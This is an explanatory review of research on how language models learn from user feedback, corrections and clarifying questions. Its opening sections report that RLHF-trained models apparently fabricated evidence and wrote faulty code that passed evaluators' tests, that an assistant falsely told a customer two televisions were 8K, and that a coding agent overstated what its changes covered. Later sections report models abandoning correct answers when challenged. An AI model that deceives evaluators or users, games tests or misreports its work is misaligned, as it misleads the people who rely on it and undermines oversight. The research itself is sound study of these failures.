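The share of correct answers barely changed after training. The models invented more convincing evidence for wrong answers about stories. Their faulty programs became harder to read but more likely to pass the tests that evaluators wrote. Evaluators spent as much time as before, or slightly more, on these answers, so carelessness doesn't explain the result.

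A later re-examination by Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, gives good reason to doubt that ordinary RLHF caused the effect. It found that the reward models were never given the story. The language model was given only the beginning, which in about 87% of cases wasn't enough to determine the answer. The language model could therefore hardly learn to answer correctly, and the reward model could score arguments on little more than how plausible they sounded.

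When they gave both models the full story, switched to a newer language model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the story short again, accuracy stayed close to chance, though it no longer fell as the reward rose. They re-ran only the version with general preferences and didn't repeat the human study. They also didn't re-run the programming experiment, in which about a third of the problems had also been cut short.

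The critique weakens the claim that standard training teaches models to mislead people. It also suggests that withholding the evidence from a judge can make the training ineffective. However, Chandna and colleagues restored the story to the language model at the same time, so their result doesn't isolate the judge's role.

### Waiting for the outcome

One remedy is to ask people for a rating after they know what happened. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping assistant that could see each product's features, while the customer had to ask about them. The researchers trained one version on ratings given right after the conversation and another on ratings given after *hindsight simulation*, in which a language model simulated the customer's purchase and showed whether the product met the customer's needs. A language model also supplied the ratings for training.

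They then tested both versions with 200 people:

| | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on hindsight ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (out of 5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Usefulness of the decision (−1 to 1) | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A developer who looked only at the immediate ratings would have thought the two assistants equally good. In one example, the version trained on immediate ratings claimed that two televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, when neither did.

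*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found a similar pattern. Training on satisfaction raised the share of top-rated answers to more than 80%, and misleading language also became more common.

Liang and colleagues argue that simulated outcomes can help even if they are somewhat inaccurate, because the assistant's claims don't influence them. But the simulation needs information from outside the conversation, which in the experiment came from a table of product features. A simulator given only the transcripts of the two flight agents would predict the same outcome for both. If it also had the airline's records, the developer could check the booking instead of simulating the outcome.

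Waiting for real outcomes avoids this problem, and Kongsilp suggests watching for returned goods and cancelled bookings. But these signals, like long-term satisfaction, arrive late and can have other causes, such as a change of plans.

### Showing evidence and checking results

An agent's product can also show users evidence for the agent's claims, such as a confirmation fetched from the airline or the results of running the code. The evidence should cover what the user asked for and come from a source the agent can't write to, since a model that can invent a booking can also invent its reference number. After its code built successfully, one of the coding agents described above reported that all its changes were in place, but the part it had changed didn't cover the workflow the user needed. Long logs are a poor substitute, because few users will read them and an agent may learn to produce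 them for show.

A program can check the result without relying on the user. It can look for the booking in the airline's database, and training can ignore any thanks that follow a failed check. This is the most reliable remedy for the flight example, and in WebShop it kept a model's score above 55 for most of a year. But a check covers only what its designer thought to include. A database lookup can confirm that the flight exists but not whether the passenger minds leaving at five in the morning. *ARGUS* (2026) describes simulated conversations that passed a check of the final result even though the simulated user had taken a shortcut.

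Developers therefore still need users' reactions to learn what users prefer. They could record what the user was able to see along with each reaction, and not count thanks for an unverified booking as evidence that the booking exists. That would leave fewer examples to train on, and most would come from tasks that are easy to check. Relying on those tasks may also be risky, since Kongsilp's models trained on true outcomes improved at the airline tasks that supplied most of their lessons and got worse at the others.

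## How well models act on corrections in a conversation

Most users who correct a model aren't trying to train it. They just want the next answer to be better.

*Uptake* is the share of valid corrections after which the model's next answer fixes the fault. *Yielding* is the share of correct answers that the model gives up when a user wrongly challenges them. Measuring only one can be badly misleading, because a model that accepts every objection may have excellent uptake while abandoning every right answer that a user doubts. Similarly, a model that never changes its answer has no yielding, but it also fixes no faults.

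Suppose users challenge 100 answers, of which 70 are wrong and 30 are right. A model with 60% uptake and 40% yielding fixes 42 and spoils 12, so the number of right answers rises from 30 to 60. Now suppose users challenge everything, including a lot of good work, so that only 10 of the 100 answers are wrong. The same model fixes 6 and spoils 36, and the number of right answers falls from 90 to 60. If w is the share of challenged answers that are wrong, u is uptake and y is yielding, then

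share right after the challenge = wu + (1 − w)(1 − y)

Challenges do more good than harm when w, the share of them that are justified, is above y / (u + y), which is 40% for this model.

The usual test of whether a model yields when a user doubts it is to ask a question with a known answer and then reply "are you sure?", whether or not the model was right. Laban, Murakhovs'ka and colleagues ran this test on ten models with seven classification tasks in *Are You Sure?* (2023). The models changed their answers 46% of the time on average, and all ten became less accurate, by an average of 17%. The 46% includes changes from wrong answers to right ones, but the loss of accuracy means that the models more often changed right answers to wrong ones. These scores are out of date because developers have since changed how they train models. Not all of these changes have helped, since rewarding clicks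 can also reward agreement.

Xu, Xu and colleagues (2026) test for both kinds of failure by giving models evidence instead of objections. In their benchmark, BeliefTrack, a model has to discover a rule or diagnose a circuit from information given over several turns. The number of possible conclusions is finite, so a program can check the model's conclusion after every turn. A model can fail to update a conclusion when it should, abandon one that should stand, or let irrelevant information influence it. The researchers found severe failures in several models that had no special preparation for the task. A model could do well on this benchmark and still give in to a user who insists without offering evidence.

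### Fixes that the correction didn't cause

Models often fix a fault when asked to improve an answer, even if nobody tells them what is wrong, so the share of faults fixed after a correction overstates the correction's effect. In the September 2026 experiment by Don-Yehiya and colleagues on 1,000 real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash resolved 89% with the user's feedback and 70% without it. It resolved 215 complaints only with the feedback, roughly 72% of the about 300 it had failed to resolve without it.

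With feedback, the smaller Qwen3-8B resolved about 37% of the roughly 740 complaints it couldn't resolve alone, about half the larger model's rate. Its overall gain was still larger (27 points against 19) because it had more complaints left to fix. Don-Yehiya and colleagues' conclusion that smaller models benefit more from feedback therefore holds for the overall gain, but not for how well the models use a correction when they need one.

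These figures rest on the unreliable automatic scores for real complaints, and they cover a single revision, which the researchers explicitly requested.

### When good feedback isn't enough

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) tested how well models use near-ideal feedback over several attempts. One model answered a question, and if the answer was wrong, a second model, GPT-4.1 mini, explained the mistake. GPT-4.1 mini had the correct answer and, for some tasks, a full worked solution, but a filter masked the final answer if it appeared in the explanation. The first model then tried again, with all its earlier attempts and the feedback on them in its context, for up to ten rounds.

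Jiang and colleagues tested Llama 3.3, two versions of Llama 4, and Claude 3.7 Sonnet with and without extended thinking, on nine sets of questions with definite answers. Accuracy typically rose quickly for two to four rounds of feedback and then levelled off. For each set, they estimated the accuracy a model would reach if it acted on all the feedback. Even the best models ended 15 to 25 percentage points below this estimate on AIME 2024, a mathematics competition, and 3 to 8 points below it on GPQA, a set of hard science questions. AIME has only 30 problems, so the gap there is about five to eight problems.

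On multiple-choice questions, the models often returned to the same one or two options, even after being told those were wrong. This is particularly odd because anyone could solve a four-option question by the fourth attempt just by crossing off each rejected option.

Detailed feedback helped. Llama 4 Maverick reached 73% on AIME with GPT-4.1 mini's explanations, 27 points more than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On GPQA, it reached 96.5%, a gain of 11 points.

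Poor feedback caused some of the remaining errors. Jiang and colleagues used another model, o4-mini, to classify the problems that the two versions of Claude still hadn't solved after ten rounds. It attributed 25–31% of the unsolved problems on MMLU Pro and TriviaQA, which test broad knowledge, to poor feedback, and none of those on AIME. It attributed most of the rest to Claude's failure to apply clear and accurate feedback. Human annotators agreed with 96% of its classifications in a sample.

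The researchers then looked for reasons why models resist feedback:

| Possible cause | What they checked | What they found |
|---|---|---|
| Familiar subjects | Wikipedia page views for the people and things in the questions | No consistent pattern |
| Long reasoning | Number of steps a problem should take | Very little correlation |
| Questions that defeat every model | Overlap between the questions different models failed to fix | Little overlap |
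| Failure to understand the feedback | Whether the model said it understood | It said yes more than 95% of the time |
| Confidence | How much 50 sampled answers varied | Confident answers barely improved |

More than 96% of the time, the models also responded that they would update their view of the problem, but then they often didn't. A reply such as "you're right, I'll fix that" is therefore poor evidence that a model will act on the correction, and it doesn't rule out that the model misunderstood.

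Confidence is the only one of these factors that clearly predicted resistance. Jiang and colleagues grouped the sampled answers by their final result and calculated the *semantic entropy*:

H = −Σ P(C) log P(C)

where P(C) is the probability of each group. If all 50 samples give the same result, H is 0. If they divide evenly between two results, it is 0.69. Near zero, feedback fixed almost none of the wrong answers, while at higher values it fixed 40–80%. An early version of the paper listed overconfidence among the causes ruled out, but Jiang and colleagues reversed this in the published version.

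It is less clear that confidence causes the resistance. Because the researchers sampled the answers after the model had seen the feedback, low entropy on a wrong answer may partly just mean that the feedback hadn't changed the model's answer.

The researchers also kept every correct answer and gave feedback only on wrong ones, so accuracy couldn't fall, and the experiment didn't test whether models abandon correct answers when challenged. The models' more confident answers were more often right initially, so the resistance to feedback that limited their improvement here might help when a user is mistaken. Testing this would require equally persuasive feedback claiming that correct answers are wrong.

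Everyday corrections can be much easier to apply than these. A user who writes "the budget is 3 million, not 2" has supplied the answer, whereas Jiang and colleagues deliberately withheld the answers. When given an explanation of the fix, both models that Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested corrected most of the planted errors.

### Instructions that arrive in pieces

People also correct models without saying that anything is wrong. A user makes an incomplete request, the model fills the gaps with guesses, and the user then adds details that contradict those guesses. Laban, Hayashi and colleagues (2025) simulated this in *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation*, using 600 instructions for six tasks. They split each instruction into pieces and had GPT-4o-mini play a user who revealed at most one piece per message. Each conversation ended when the model answered correctly or the user had no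 pieces left to reveal.

They ran each instruction ten times on each of 15 models, the newest of which date from spring 2025. For comparison, the models also received the original instruction in one message, and all the pieces together as a list. The scores for Gemini 2.5 Pro, out of 100, were:

| Task | Original instruction | All pieces in one message | One piece at a time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Python functions | 97 | 96 | 68 |
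| Database queries | 97 | 95 | 44 |
| Calls to other software | 98 | 98 | 36 |
| Captions for tables | 55 | 57 | 46 |
| Maths word problems | 90 | 89 | 64 |
| Summaries of several documents | 31 | 32 | 25 |

Across all models and tasks, giving the instruction in pieces over several messages lowered scores by an average of 39%. Giving the same pieces in one message lowered them by only about 5%, so rewording the instruction was not the main cause of the drop. The two reasoning models, o3 and DeepSeek-R1, did no better than the others. In a smaller test with two versions of GPT-4o, splitting an instruction into just two pieces was enough to hurt performance.

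Laban and colleagues tested whether the models had become less able or less reliable. They defined *aptitude* as the 90th percentile of a model's ten scores on an instruction, and *unreliability* as the gap between the 90th and 10th percentiles. Aptitude fell by 16% on average, while unreliability rose by 112%. The models could often still do the task, but their scores varied much more between attempts at the same instruction.

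This split depends heavily on how aptitude and unreliability are defined. Four of the six tasks are marked right or wrong. On those tasks, a model that succeeds in all ten runs and one that succeeds in five both have an aptitude of 100, but the first has an unreliability of 0 and the second 100. Many people would say a model has lost some ability if its success rate halves.

Making the models less random didn't solve the problem. At the lowest temperature setting, which makes a model nearly always choose its most probable next token, GPT-4o's unreliability fell from 18 to 3 when it received the original instruction in one message, but only from 41 to 32 when the instruction arrived in pieces. Small differences early in a conversation apparently still led to very different results.

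### How an early guess persists

One of the maths problems shows how this can happen. Jay makes 20 snowballs an hour, 2 melt every 15 minutes, and he wants 60. The user mentions the melting last, when a model may already have answered three hours. If the model starts again, it subtracts the 8 that melt each hour from the 20 he makes, gets 12 an hour, and correctly answers five hours. If it adjusts its old answer instead, it might calculate that 24 snowballs melt in three hours, add the 1.2 hours needed to replace them, and answer 4.2 hours. This leaves out the snowballs that melt during the extra 1.2 hours.

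Laban and colleagues identify four behaviors that make such errors more likely. The models gave complete answers too early and relied too much on those answers when writing new ones. They paid more attention to the first and last messages than to those in between. They wrote long replies full of assumptions, which they could later confuse with the user's requirements. A model's own text stays in its context alongside the user's, so a wrong guess can influence every later answer. In *Learning to Learn from Language Feedback with Social Meta-Learning*, Cook, Antognini and colleagues (2026) report that models gave fewer premature answers after being trained to use a conversation to solve problems.

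The best evidence that a model's earlier answers make its later ones worse comes from a test in which the user repeated all the information in a final message. On four of the tasks, GPT-4o scored 59 when the user gave the information one piece at a time and 77 after the recap. It scored 91 when the same list of pieces opened a new conversation. The recap and the new conversation's opening message both contained all the necessary information, so the earlier exchange seems to have lowered the score by about 14 points. A user whose conversation has gone wrong may do better to start a new one with a complete request than to keep correcting the old one.

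Repeating all the earlier pieces with every new message helped less, raising GPT-4o's score from 59 to 65. A product could do this automatically, but it couldn't save the repetition for the last message because it can't predict which message will be the last.

The study used simulated users, who revealed what they wanted more slowly than real people usually do. But they always gave the model everything it needed and rarely strayed from the subject. Laban and colleagues think real conversations are probably harder. The study's scores are not estimates of how models released in 2026 would perform.

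### How long a correction lasts

A user who asks for half-page summaries may get one in the next reply and a two-page summary five messages later. The correction is still in the context, but the model has to recognise that it applies. The PrefEval benchmark tests a similar situation, in which a user reveals a preference and, after a long stretch of unrelated conversation, asks a question to which the preference is relevant. *UPSHIFT* (Wang, Lizhanhao and colleagues, 2026) reports that Qwen3-8B identified the right preference in 78% of cases but, according to an automatic judge, followed the preference in only 69% of its written answers.

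A product can carry a correction into later conversations by adding a *memory note* to their context. The note is a short description, such as "prefers half-page summaries". The agent that infers preferences from users' edits works this way. Users can read a note and delete it if it is wrong, but whoever writes the note has to decide how widely the correction applies. If "too long" was about one report, a general note will make other answers too short.

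Another option is *retrieval*, in which the product keeps past conversations, searches them when a new request arrives, and adds the most relevant feedback to the context. This preserves the user's own words and the task that prompted them. However, the search may miss an old correction if the new request uses different words or concerns another subject. Notes and retrieved feedback both take up space in the context, and the PrefEval results show that a model doesn't always follow what is in its context.

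MemoryBench, which Li and colleagues used to test their selective updates, measures how well systems learn from accumulated feedback. The 2025 paper that introduced it described existing memory systems as far from satisfactory. Training on the feedback doesn't easily solve the problem, since self-distillation on whole messages hardly changed Qwen3-8B's average score in Li and colleagues' test.

### Steering a model towards one user's preferences

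UPSHIFT changes the model's *hidden states*, the lists of numbers that each layer computes as the model processes text. If a user repeatedly asks for shorter answers, the hidden states for the revised answers should differ from those for the original ones in a consistent way. UPSHIFT estimates that difference and adds it to the hidden states when the model answers a new request. It does not change the model's weights or store notes or old conversations for use in the context.

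In the version that worked best, the method first averages the hidden states over all the tokens in the model's first reply in a conversation, and does the same for its last reply. It subtracts one average from the other, then averages the results over the user's conversations:

v = (1/S) Σ (h_last − h_first)

where S is the number of conversations. When the model answers a new request, the method changes each hidden state z at a chosen layer to z + αv. The setting α controls how strongly the user's past feedback affects the answer.

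Averaging is supposed to separate lasting preferences from everything else that changes during a conversation, such as a move from a recipe to a shopping list or a corrected date. If these other changes point in unrelated directions across conversations, averaging 60 conversations shrinks them to about an eighth of their usual size (1/√60), while a change that occurs every time remains. The method therefore suits habits of style better than individual facts, because a corrected budget figure comes up once and largely disappears in the average.

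Wang and colleagues tested this on 40 simulated users, each based on a public LinkedIn profile that the assistant couldn't see. Each user had 60 conversations with Qwen3-8B and 60 with Qwen3-32B. The researchers then asked for answers on ten new topics per user, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, which had the user's profile, judged which answers that user would prefer. They converted the results to Elo ratings, the system used to rank chess players. The best version raised Qwen3-8B's rating from 1,364 to 1,605 and Qwen3-32B's from 1,342 to 1,592. A 241-point lead corresponds to winning about 80% of comparisons.

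Much of that improvement may have little to do with the individual user. Most people probably want some of the same changes to a first answer, and the average would capture those too. Wang and colleagues checked this for five users by steering the model with directions taken from other people. A user's own direction scored 32 to 72 points higher than other people's on the smaller model and 37 to 105 points higher on the larger one, which corresponds to winning about 55–65% of comparisons. The personal part of the gain looks much smaller than the total, although one can't simply subtract the ratings because they come from different sets of comparisons.

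On PrefEval, steering also raised the share of answers that followed the user's stated preference from 69% to 76%. In that test the user has already revealed the preference, so the method doesn't have to infer it from repeated corrections. No real users judged any of the answers, and someone's job history may be a poor guide to how they like things explained.

A single direction also can't represent a preference that depends on the task, such as a preference for short report summaries but long emails. Wang and colleagues suggest using several directions and choosing between them, which would bring back the problem of deciding where each correction applies. The method needs access to the model's hidden states, so users of closed models can't add it themselves. A developer may also have to recalculate every user's direction after updating the model, and would need to keep the old conversations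 to do so.

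## Interpreting vague and incomplete corrections

Users often show that they are unhappy with an answer without saying what they want instead. A *vague correction* leaves open what was wrong, how to fix it, or how widely the correction applies. A model can respond by checking its work, inferring what the user probably meant, or asking for clarification.

### What users leave out

The examples below are replies to a summary of a report:

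| What is missing | Example | What the model has to do | What failure looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| The fault | "No, that's wrong." | Find the fault | It changes a correct figure and keeps the wrong one |
| The place | "One of these is off." | Link the remark to the right passage | It rewrites the wrong item in a list |
| The remedy | "Too stiff." | Infer what the user wants instead | It adds jokes when the user wanted plainer words |
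| The scope | "No bullet points." | Judge how widely the correction applies | It refuses to use bullets for a packing list a week later |
| Any explicit complaint | "Give me a short overview for my colleagues." | Recognise that the user is asking again | It sends nearly the same summary |

A message can leave out several of these things at once. "That's wrong" gives neither the fault nor its place nor the remedy.

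When a correction leaves out what is wrong or where, a model can often find the fault by checking the source report, which shows which figure is wrong. The report doesn't show what the user means by "too stiff" or whether they dislike bullet points in general, so when the remedy or scope is missing, the model needs to infer it or ask.

The model also has to keep what the user didn't criticise. If it makes a summary less stiff by changing "3.2 million" to "a few million", it loses the exact figure. And it has to detect when the user may be mistaken, because users sometimes object to correct answers.

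Repeated requests are easy to miss because they contain no complaint. In *Navigating Rifts in Human-LLM Grounding*, Shaikh, Mozannar and colleagues (2025) labelled messages from WildChat and Microsoft's Bing Chat, and found that people rephrased a failed request in about 5% of their messages and directly corrected the model in about 18%. Even when GPT-4o-mini was given the whole conversation, its labels matched those of the annotators in the study by Liu and colleagues only 49% of the time.

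### Inferring what the user meant

Bayes' rule shows what a good interpretation depends on:

P(intention | correction) ∝ P(correction | intention) × P(intention)

P(intention) is how likely the user was to want something before they wrote the correction. P(correction | intention) is how likely someone who wanted it would be to choose these words. The symbol ∝ means that the products still need scaling so that they add up to 1. With invented numbers for "too stiff", the calculation looks like this:

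| What the user wants | Before the correction | Chance of writing "too stiff" | Product | After the correction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A more conversational tone | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.10 | 0.5 |
| Less jargon | 0.3 | 0.2 | 0.06 | 0.3 |
| A shorter summary | 0.5 | 0.08 | 0.04 | 0.2 |

A shorter summary initially seems the most likely request, but the correction's wording makes it the least likely, because people who want something shorter usually say so. A model would cut the text if it ignored the wording, and would be too confident that the user wanted a different tone if it ignored what users generally want.

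The same rule applies when the user may be mistaken. Suppose a model reports budget figures correctly 95% of the time, and users object to 80% of wrong figures and 10% of right ones. When a user objects, the probability that the figure is wrong is

(0.05 × 0.8) / (0.05 × 0.8 + 0.95 × 0.1) ≈ 0.30

The objection makes an error six times as likely as before, but the figure is still probably right. The model should reread the report and quote the relevant line before deciding whether to change the number. If the user says "too stiff", there is little to check, because users are the authority on their own taste.

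### When to ask

In the example above, the model could revise the summary for the likeliest reading, a more conversational tone, and would be wrong half the time. If a wrong revision costs 1, the expected cost is 0.5. If a question that settles the matter costs *c*, asking is better when *c* is below 0.5. More generally, if the likeliest reading has probability *p* and a wrong revision costs *L*, asking is better when

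c < (1 − p) × L

In practice, a clarifying question may not resolve the ambiguity. If it does with probability *q*, and the model otherwise uses the most likely reading, the expected loss from asking is *c* + (1 − *q*) × 0.5 in the example. Asking is then worthwhile only if *c* is below 0.5*q*. A question the user has already answered has a *q* of zero, so it is never worth asking.

Repeated questions annoy people. *CollabLLM* (Wu, Galley and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 201 people writing documents with an AI assistant. Some used an ordinary model instructed to ask questions, and one participant complained that it had "asked me the same questions over and over". The published time savings imply that people using it took about 6% longer than people using the same model without those instructions. A fourth question in a row probably annoys people more than the first.

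Showing someone a draft can work better than asking them a question, because a person who can't explain "too stiff" may recognise the right tone immediately when they see it. Reading a wrong version of a one-sentence summary might take only 0.1 units of effort. If the model had to try the interpretations in order until one fitted, it would produce an average of 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7 wrong versions, which would take 0.07 units to read. For a long report, where each wrong version takes 1 unit, the same process would take 0.7. The simple threshold of 0.5 counts only the first wrong revision, so it slightly understates how useful asking is.

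The calculation changes when an agent is about to do something it can't undo. Suppose a user says that some files "look out of date" and the agent is 95% sure that they want the files deleted. If a mistaken deletion counts as a loss of 100, the expected loss from acting is 5, so almost any question is worth asking. This depends heavily on how accurate the 95% is. An agent that wrongly put the probability at 99.9% would calculate an expected loss of 0.1 and might delete the files without asking. The rule also compares only acting and asking, and the agent may have a better option, such as moving the files to an archive folder and telling the user where they are.

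### How widely a correction applies

When a user writes "no bullet points", a model usually can't tell from that one message whether the request applies to the current summary or to everything it writes for that user. Repeated corrections help make this clear, and Wang and colleagues relied on such repetition when they averaged changes across a user's conversations.

Suppose 30% of users who receive a bulleted summary dislike bullets generally. Those users complain 80% of the time, and the others, who might object to bullets only in a particular document, complain 20% of the time. After one complaint, the probability that the user generally dislikes bullets is 63%. A second complaint in another conversation raises it to 87%, but if the user instead gets a bulleted answer and doesn't comment, it falls back to 30%.

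A model that stops using bullets after the first complaint never receives this second piece of evidence, so the user's silence fits both readings. The model could mention that it will leave bullets out of future summaries, which gives the user an easy chance to object.

Models can also apply a correction too widely even when the user has stated its scope. *RLVF* (Stephan, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2024) tested this with 100 instructions that each applied only in certain situations. One was to respond with only code to specific Python coding questions. That instruction applies to a request for a basic queue in Python, but not to the similar-looking question of whether Python or Julia is more popular.

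Their method, C3PO, has GPT-4 write requests of both kinds and adds unrelated ones from an existing dataset. The model being trained answers them all, then revises its answers to the requests within scope. Training combines three penalties:

loss = DPO(within scope) + λ₁ × imitation(unrelated) + λ₂ × imitation(similar but outside scope)

The DPO term favours the revised answers over the originals. The imitation terms train the model to keep giving its original answers everywhere else, with λ₁ and λ₂ setting their weight. The results for a 7-billion-parameter model from Mistral were:

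| Method | Improvement where the instruction applied | Change where it didn't apply |
|---|---|---|
| Instruction in the prompt | 0.68 | 0.50 |
| Same, but the model first reasons about whether it applies | 0.40 | 0.25 |
| DPO within scope only | 0.33 | 0.52 |
| Imitating the revised answers | 0.47 | 0.27 |
| Same, plus the original answers elsewhere | 0.37 | 0.13 |
| C3PO | 0.56 | 0.15 |

Improvement scores range from −1 to 1, and change scores range from 0 to 1, with lower change scores being better. Putting the instruction in the prompt produced the largest improvement, but the model also changed many answers it should have left alone, even though the prompt told it to apply the instruction only where relevant. Having the model reason first reduced both the improvement and the unwanted changes. C3PO kept most of the improvement and avoided most of the unwanted changes.

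The experiment used an old model, and current ones probably respect stated limits better. It also didn't test whether a model can infer a scope that the user left out. GPT-4 decided which requests were within scope. If the user had said only "no bullet points", GPT-4 would have had to guess the scope, and the model would then have been trained on that guess.

### How often models ask

Most tests of clarifying questions begin with an incomplete request, not a vague correction. In both cases the model has to detect that something is missing. But after a correction it can also use the rejected draft, so performance in one case may not carry over to the other.

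Shaikh and colleagues report that language models are a third as likely as people to ask for or offer clarification. The people in this comparison are the models' own users, who clarified in 6% of messages, while the models did so in 2%. In conversations where a person played the assistant, that person also clarified in only 2% of messages. Those conversations involved different tasks, so they don't establish how often a model should ask, but they make the threefold difference much less striking. GPT-4o-mini labelled the messages, and at such low rates a few labelling errors could also change the ratio.

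The models differed more clearly from human assistants in other behaviour. Users made about 16 times as many follow-up requests as the models did, but only 1.7 times as many as the human assistants did. The models gave more than the user had reasonably asked for in 45% of their messages, compared with 5% for the human assistants. Long answers can save the user a follow-up, but they also commit the model to guesses that the user then has to correct.

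Users are more likely to correct a model or repeat a request if they have just done so. In WildChat, they did this after 12% of opening exchanges, but 30% of the time when their previous message was already a correction or repeated request. This doesn't show that the first failure caused the second, because some requests are harder than others.

Shaikh and colleagues also built RIFTS, a benchmark of 1,740 opening requests. They trained a model to predict from the request alone whether the user would later correct the answer, clarify something, ask for more or do none of these. RIFTS uses requests for which this prediction was correct and especially confident. Depending on the prediction, a model tested on RIFTS should ask a clarifying question, offer a follow-up or simply answer. The models tested, including GPT-4o and o3-mini, behaved as expected on 96% of requests that needed only an answer,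 but on just 2% of the others. Their average score was 23%.

The benchmark's definition of correct behaviour is debatable. It classifies "What causes tailbone pain?" as a request that needs clarification, but many people would prefer a list of common causes. When the researchers used a forecaster to decide when to instruct Llama 3.1 8B to ask for clarification, its score rose to 54%. That result is partly circular, because a similar forecaster had selected the test requests.

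### Coding agents with missing information

Coding tasks offer firmer evidence because a program can check the result. Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), in *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)*, took 300 software and database tasks and introduced three to five gaps into each. Some gaps were missing values, such as how short a "quick pit stop" has to be, and others were ambiguous or contradictory instructions. Agents could send questions to a simulated person. The table shows how often they succeeded with up to three attempts:

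| Model | Databases, all information given | Databases, agent had to ask | Software, all information given | Software, agent had to ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 86% | 5% | 67% | 2% |
| GPT-5.4 | 86% | 17% | 67% | 1% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 89% | 35% | 85% | 5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 91% | 39% | 69% | 9% |

The drop is large partly because an agent had to resolve every gap to pass a task. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps in database tasks. If it had an independent 61% chance of resolving each of four gaps, it would resolve all four 14% of the time on a single attempt.

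Trinh and colleagues also penalise needless questions. They use the harmonic mean of *recall*, the share of gaps the agent resolved, and *precision*, the share of its questions that addressed a gap:

score = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

An agent that asked 50 questions, only four of them relevant, and resolved four of five gaps would score 14.5%. On software tasks, no model resolved more than half the gaps. GPT-5.4 asked too few questions and resolved 27%, although about half of its questions were relevant. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 35%, but only 26% of its questions were relevant.

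Many of these gaps become visible only during the work, so a model that asks all its questions at the beginning would miss them. Claude Opus 4.6 resolved 61% of the gaps when it could inspect the database, but 11% when it couldn't. The benchmark doesn't show how often agents should ask in ordinary work, because the researchers kept only tasks in which guessing almost never succeeded.

Vijayvargiya, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Ambig-SWE*, tested whether agents can tell incomplete tasks from complete ones. They had GPT-4o shorten 500 reports of software bugs, then gave agents either version. Some prompts merely allowed questions, while others stressed that asking was critical. For four of the six models, the error rates were:

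| Model | Missed a needed question, questions allowed | Asked needlessly, questions allowed | Missed a needed question, questions stressed | Asked needlessly, questions stressed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 44% | 8% | 18% | 3% |
| Claude Sonnet 3.5 | 81% | 0% | 10% | 36% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 57% | 46% | 6% | 93% |
| Qwen 3 Coder | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

Stressing the need to ask questions made Llama ask almost regardless of whether it needed to, and had no effect on Qwen. Only Claude Sonnet 4 both asked fewer unnecessary questions and failed less often to ask necessary ones. These models date from 2025 or earlier, and the results cover only questions asked in the first three turns, so they would exclude any that arose later.

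Agents used the answers well when they did ask. When it had to ask questions, Claude Sonnet 4 reached 89% of the success rate it had with complete reports. It asked roughly four questions per task, compared with six for Qwen, but obtained almost as much information. It read the code first and asked only about what it couldn't find there. Some of the other models asked about details that were already in the code or that the person reporting the bug might not know.

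Newer systems still have trouble when requirements arrive over time. *SWE-INTERACT* (2026) simulates a developer who starts with incomplete instructions, inspects the agent's work and asks for changes. This roughly halved the success rates of the strongest models. The agents usually got the missing information, but they introduced bugs and forgot earlier requirements as feedback accumulated. Preserving the parts of the work that the user hasn't criticised appears to be at least as difficult as knowing what to ask.

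*SWE-Clar* (Li, Wang et al., 2026) tested nine recent models on 100 tasks based on freelance software jobs that had each paid at least $4,000. The agents had to ask a simulated client all their questions before writing any code. In a separate run, they answered questions about what the client wanted. GPT-6 Astra scored 87.5% on these questions and delivered software that passed every test in 67% of tasks. The other eight models had pass rates between 39% and 63%.

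These results suggest that current agents can obtain most of the missing information when told to ask. They don't show whether the agents would have noticed the gaps themselves, because the instructions required them to seek clarification. The models that understood the requirements better also delivered working software more often (a correlation of 0.89), but stronger models may be better at both. GPT-6 Astra may have had a small advantage, since the researchers used it to identify the requirements that the questions were based on.

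### Training models to ask

Ordinary preference training can discourage questions. If a judge compares only the next reply, a full draft usually looks more helpful than a question, even when it rests on a wrong guess. *CollabLLM* instead rewards a reply for what happens later. A language model plays the user for a few more turns, and the reply earns the average score of the simulated conversations:

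reward of reply = average of (task success − length penalty + interactivity rating)

In one example, a user asked for code to split a text file into words. The untrained model, Llama 3.1 8B, wrote code that also converted the text to lower case and removed common words, which the user didn't want. The trained model first asked the user about such choices. A judge of immediate helpfulness rated the wrong code above the question. A correctness check gave both responses zero, because the code was wrong and the question contained no code. The question earned a much higher reward only when the simulation continued for another two or three turns.

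With the best training method on these tests, Llama solved 13% of coding problems in simulated conversations, compared with 9% before training and 11% with instructions to ask questions. It solved 16.5% of mathematics problems, compared with 11% and 12.5%. The interactivity rating is weaker evidence of progress because the training rewarded it directly.

The trained model also asked more needless questions. On a separate test of ambiguous and clear questions, it asked for clarification on 53% of the ambiguous ones, up from 16% before training, and on 28% of the clear ones, up from 10%. If one in ten questions were ambiguous, the trained model would ask roughly 4 more useful clarifying questions and 16 more needless ones for every 100 questions it received. That would be worthwhile only if a wrong answer were much worse than an extra question.

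In Wu and colleagues' study with 201 people, the trained model raised satisfaction by 17.6% and reduced the time people spent by 10.4% compared with the untrained one. These results from real users suggest that training a model to ask questions can help, at least with writing. Some participants still complained that the assistant had asked them to repeat information. Everyone had to stay for at least eight turns, even if they would have been happy with the second draft, which may have hidden some of the drawbacks of asking questions.

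*Social meta-learning*, Cook and colleagues' method, trains a model to learn from someone who knows more. A student model attempts a problem, and a teacher model that can see the answer or test results guides it without solving the problem. The teacher needn't be a stronger model. The student has up to four turns, and training reinforces conversations that end with a correct answer.

The main version trained Google's 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 on 2,000 competition mathematics problems. The researchers then tested it on easier problems whose details arrived one piece at a time. The training raised its accuracy on these from 63% to 70%, while training on single answers raised it only to 64%. All the training problems had been complete from the start, so the model had learned something general about using information as it arrived.

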